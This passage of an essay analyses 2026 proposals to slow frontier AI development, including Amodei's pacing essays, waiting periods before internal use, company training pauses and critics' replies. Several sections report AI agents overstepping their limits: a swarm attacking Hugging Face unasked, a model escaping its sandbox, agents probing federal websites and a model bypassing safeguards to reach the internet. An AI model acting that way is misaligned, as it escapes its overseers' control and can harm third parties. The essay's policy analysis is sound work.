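The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share these doubts, so "many" could mean a small minority of a large workforce. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and their account fits public statements by both companies' leaders that development is getting too fast to keep safe. The story is good evidence of serious disagreement, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

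These doubts differ from those about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, whose developers feared what outsiders would do with the model and so had good reason to choose carefully who could use it. Restricting customers does little if the danger is that the model deceives its own developers or escapes their control. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A waiting period tied to public release would not restrict how developers use such models internally.

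An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point in reply to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases.

Some people see a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get results without being able to direct the model freely, which would probably reduce misuse. But a few companies would then have abilities that nobody else could inspect or match, which is close to what Altman has called unacceptable.

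## Slowing training and internal use

In 2026, much of the argument for caution shifted from release to training and internal deployment, which limits on customer access don't cover. If models help build their successors, as the evidence on research speed-ups suggests, a model that behaves badly can, before its release, pass its faults on to the next one. Its help would also make the next model arrive sooner.

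In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted companies to use the time to work on shared safety protocols, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly, but the companies kept training.

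Amodei now wants to slow down, but he still thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. It is a weaker answer to the whole letter, because legislators and auditors could have used six months in 2023 without a misbehaving model to study.

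### The September 2026 essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains without halting them, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the term slightly differently, as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is built in a given country. A company could meet the first definition but not the second if it made smaller gains per model but trained models more often, and so still reached a dangerous level on the original date.

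Anthropic and OpenAI had already supported ways to slow AI development. Fudan University described an earlier Anthropic proposal for the leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted an international body able to slow development. Amodei added a plan and a claim that the matter was urgent.

He gives two reasons for the urgency. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

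Only the claim about speed can be checked against measurements, and they support it only in part. The doubling that METR later estimated for Anthropic began around October 2025, well before the summer, and Epoch AI's index of released models showed no break in trend that recent. Amodei may have relied on internal data from unreleased models, but the public figures available in September could not have confirmed his claim.

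The incident supports a different claim, that agents in use at a leading company could already behave this badly. That would be a reason for better containment and training even if capabilities had stopped growing. But a single incident can't show whether such behaviour is getting more common.

Amodei's most alarming forecast combines the capability trend with the misalignment seen in the incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, a large gain in capability over that period is quite plausible, but it is much less clear that the gain would be enough. In the closest public tests, AISI's simulated ranges, a model breaks into one undefended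 network, which is much easier than holding a large part of the internet while its owners try to take it back. The forecast also depends on misalignment staying about the same. Reports conflict on this point, since the newest public models apparently cheat less but employees describe worse behaviour in unreleased ones.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.
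- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Only the last two steps slow anything down. The evaluators come first because a promise to go slower means little unless outsiders can check that the company is keeping it. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

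### The waiting period and Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible US law based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and wider powers to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

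The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to make chips run more efficiently and to write code for filtering data, and nobody thinks this should be illegal. At the other extreme, AI could run the whole loop with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests that companies wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

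Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step, though 14 days is much longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

The company also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.) Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not yet meet the higher standard of alignment and security it had set itself, and needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. No actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

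In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training a batch of models and would have moved the same computing power to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced this publicly. A third pointed to other sacrifices in the essay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders can't settle the question from the announcement, but the embedded evaluators could if their access covers how the company schedules its computing power.

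### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after something went wrong. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. Axios described this pause more narrowly, as a two-week halt to some of the company's reinforcement learning.

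In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Accounts of the trigger differ a little. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

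During the same pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI based the decision mainly on this model's conduct rather than on the speed of progress.

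When a company pauses after an incident, everyone can see why. The company has a specific fault to fix and a fairly clear test of when to start again, which is probably why an 11-day pause could be useful. The drawback is that the incident has to happen first. This is tolerable while incidents are small, as these were, but it would be a bad rule for a model that could do irreversible damage on its first escape. Anthropic's delay avoids that problem, but its endpoint is vaguer because outsiders don't know what the higher standard is.

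A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. In passages quoted by Downes (2026), they propose that these limits should evolve, and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

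This argument rests on a future level of ability, not on an incident or a trend. Downes dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a bit harsh, since a limit that rises only when a company has demonstrated its safeguards could hold for years. But the limit is only as strict as whoever judges the demonstration. OpenAI also suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do, but it would be hard to say which value corresponds to a danger.

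### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days when its researchers can use each model as soon as it exists. Each model improves on the last by the same amount, and the interval stays constant because better tools speed up the work as much as harder problems slow it down. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

If all work on the next model stopped during a wait of $w$ days, each cycle would take $120 + w$ days. A 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 180 days and slow progress by a third.

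But work doesn't have to stop. The researchers still have the previous model, which was the best in the company until the day before. If research goes $s$ times as fast with the newest model as with the previous one, then during the wait they get through work that would have taken $w/s$ days with the newest. The cycle becomes

$$120 + w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.2$, a 60-day wait costs only 10 days. These are the results for the three waits that Amodei mentions, with the loss of speed in brackets:

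| Wait | All work stops | Work continues, $s = 1.5$ | Work continues, $s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (10%) | 125 days (4%) | 122 days (2%) |
| 60 days | 180 days (33%) | 140 days (14%) | 130 days (8%) |
| 90 days | 210 days (43%) | 150 days (20%) | 135 days (11%) |

The true loss could be even smaller. Every cycle includes a long training run that takes about the same number of days whichever model the staff use, so a wait that overlaps with the run causes almost no delay. Researchers can also save the problems that most need the new model until the wait ends.

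However, the same wait slows progress by a larger percentage as progress speeds up. If the cycle shortened to 60 days, a 60-day wait with $s = 1.5$ would still cause a 20-day delay, but it would slow progress by 25% instead of 14%. The delay also grows if each model brings a bigger improvement. So the rule has a mild effect while AI helps research modestly and a stronger one if the feedback loop accelerates, without anyone having to detect the change. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and in this respect the comparison is good.

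More detailed modelling gives results of a similar size. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates the median delays to full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

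| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay exceeds a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another. It stays modest because research continues with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. This reason is built into the formula, and Gould and Bostock also give it. The two estimates agree partly because they were calculated with the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calls his assumptions generous, since they have the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement.

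Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would provide about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months. The agency in his proposal could set a wait that long, so the objection is more to the starting figure than to the mechanism.

Anthropic's training delay looks even smaller by this measure. Because the rest of the company's research continues, Lifland's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the next product may well come out six weeks late while the research behind it is set back only days. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 to 3 days later, the main benefit of the delay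 has to come from better security and alignment during those six weeks.

### Designing a wait

Delaying internal use of a new model can be worthwhile even if it hardly slows progress, because it guarantees time for testing before the model has broad access to the company's systems. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a rule. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an outside auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

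Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would slow progress more, but annawang thinks that it would tempt companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and that ideas for better algorithms would accumulate and then take effect all at once.

The rule also depends on measuring capabilities to decide which models it covers. If a wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than the last one, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small internal upgrades, none of them significant alone. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger the rule. This still requires a scale fine enough to detect the combined gain, and the leading models are now exceeding the range of several available scales.

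A much stricter version, which annawang attributes to the AI Futures Project, would let only models trained at least nine months earlier assist with AI research. In the four-month example, researchers would always be two or three models behind.

### Pacing or stopping

Amodei continues to oppose a stop or a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company that behaves responsibly leads its rivals to improve, because job candidates and customers start to ask them for the same practices.

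Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy pushes everyone to build faster, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the standard. He considers the standard it sets "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice can make the risks very small. He still supports several of Amodei's proposals, including that companies should stay liable for harm even when they comply with the law.

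The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. It would support resuming only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. It disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long the safety problem will take to solve. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low requires many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown couldn't provide enough time, and anyone who accepts Lifland's estimate has to want an agreement with China, however unlikely it looks.

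Lifland still considers the 14-day trial "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is much more critical. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that there are six more generations of models before Anthropic loses the ability to stop them, and that nothing happens during each wait. The waits would then gain $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. He means this as a generous estimate, and by the formula above it is, since with $s = 1.5$ the same six waits would gain only 28 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50 km/h, but he now thinks the offer is closer to 85 km/h.

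Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well, but he holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He wants the company to stop even if no competitor does, and to raise awareness.

Whether that would help depends on what the others did next. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with illustrative odds: an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone loses 20 percentage points. But suppose that a unilateral stop had some chance $q$ of setting off a general slowdown, and that a slowdown raised the odds of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping would then be better if

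$$0.95q + 0.60(1 - q) > 0.80$$

which means that $q$ has to be above about 57%. All of these figures are guesses, and someone who put the 80% at 65% would need a $q$ of only 14%. Häggström is far more pessimistic about the company's chances than the commenter is, so they can disagree about stopping even if they agree about how rivals would react.

### Starting the clock at release

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but would start it at public release, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that public release is risky but using a model to build a stronger one is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. On this view, a company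 that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to give customers access to a model shouldn't trust that model with its own research.

Patel also expects companies to release less if nobody requires them to release their models. Each release may bring a public or political reaction, especially once models start to replace white-collar workers, while internal research attracts much less attention. He cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from under 10% in the first half of the year. If that is right, Anthropic relies less on customers for experience with its models, and outsiders see a smaller share of what the models do.

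Patel's rule would reverse the logic of restricted release. Anthropic would have had to choose between dropping Mythos Preview from its research and giving it to everyone early, and a company in a close race might choose to release. Selling a version with strong safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would partly solve this, but the public would then be testing the model with its safeguards, while staff might use it without them. AdamYedidia finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that 90 days without incident would be much evidence that a model is safe for research. Customers mostly don't ask a model to design its successor, so they may never see how it behaves when doing that work.

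### When restraint helps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, had made the general case in March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He points out that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. He argues that if there are realistic scenarios in which people survive only by slowing down, refusing to consider slowing down amounts to a plan to die in those scenarios. He thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down before anyone is sure it's necessary. This fits the evidence on growth rates fairly well. A long halt is hard to justify today because the trend is uncertain, but growth is fast enough that there may be no time to build the means of halting later.

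He says restraint works best where others can verify it. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments can monitor. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the controls becomes more dangerous. A slowdown that limits only chips will therefore tend to weaken over time. Another problem is that an international body that approves new models, instead of just forbidding them, may need to see each country's technical secrets.

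Carlsmith also takes seriously the harm that slowing down could do. It could concentrate AI development and power in a few hands, let authoritarian governments gain ground, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Delayed progress could also build up and then reach a society that hasn't adapted to it. Supporters of early release have the same worry about jumps. Carlsmith still favours trying hard to gain the ability to slow down.

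### Holding back rivals

Many people outside the companies see the calls for a slowdown as a competitive move. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had given China grounds for suspicion in his September essay, which described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. His plan also asks for cooperation with China on safety while the US keeps its export controls on the country. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the US is asking China to accept limits while intending to stay ahead.

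President Trump opposes a slowdown because he suspects a plan that would let China catch up, whereas Beijing suspects a plan to keep China behind. Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. Neither suspicion is evidence that the danger is invented, and which is closer to the truth depends on the terms of the slowdown. China would gain if American companies slowed down alone, but the US would keep its lead if both countries slowed while export controls continued.

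Condon reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This falls well short of limiting training, and John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that a country will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Amodei estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China did not slow down as well, a 60-day wait that delayed American progress by four months in total would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.
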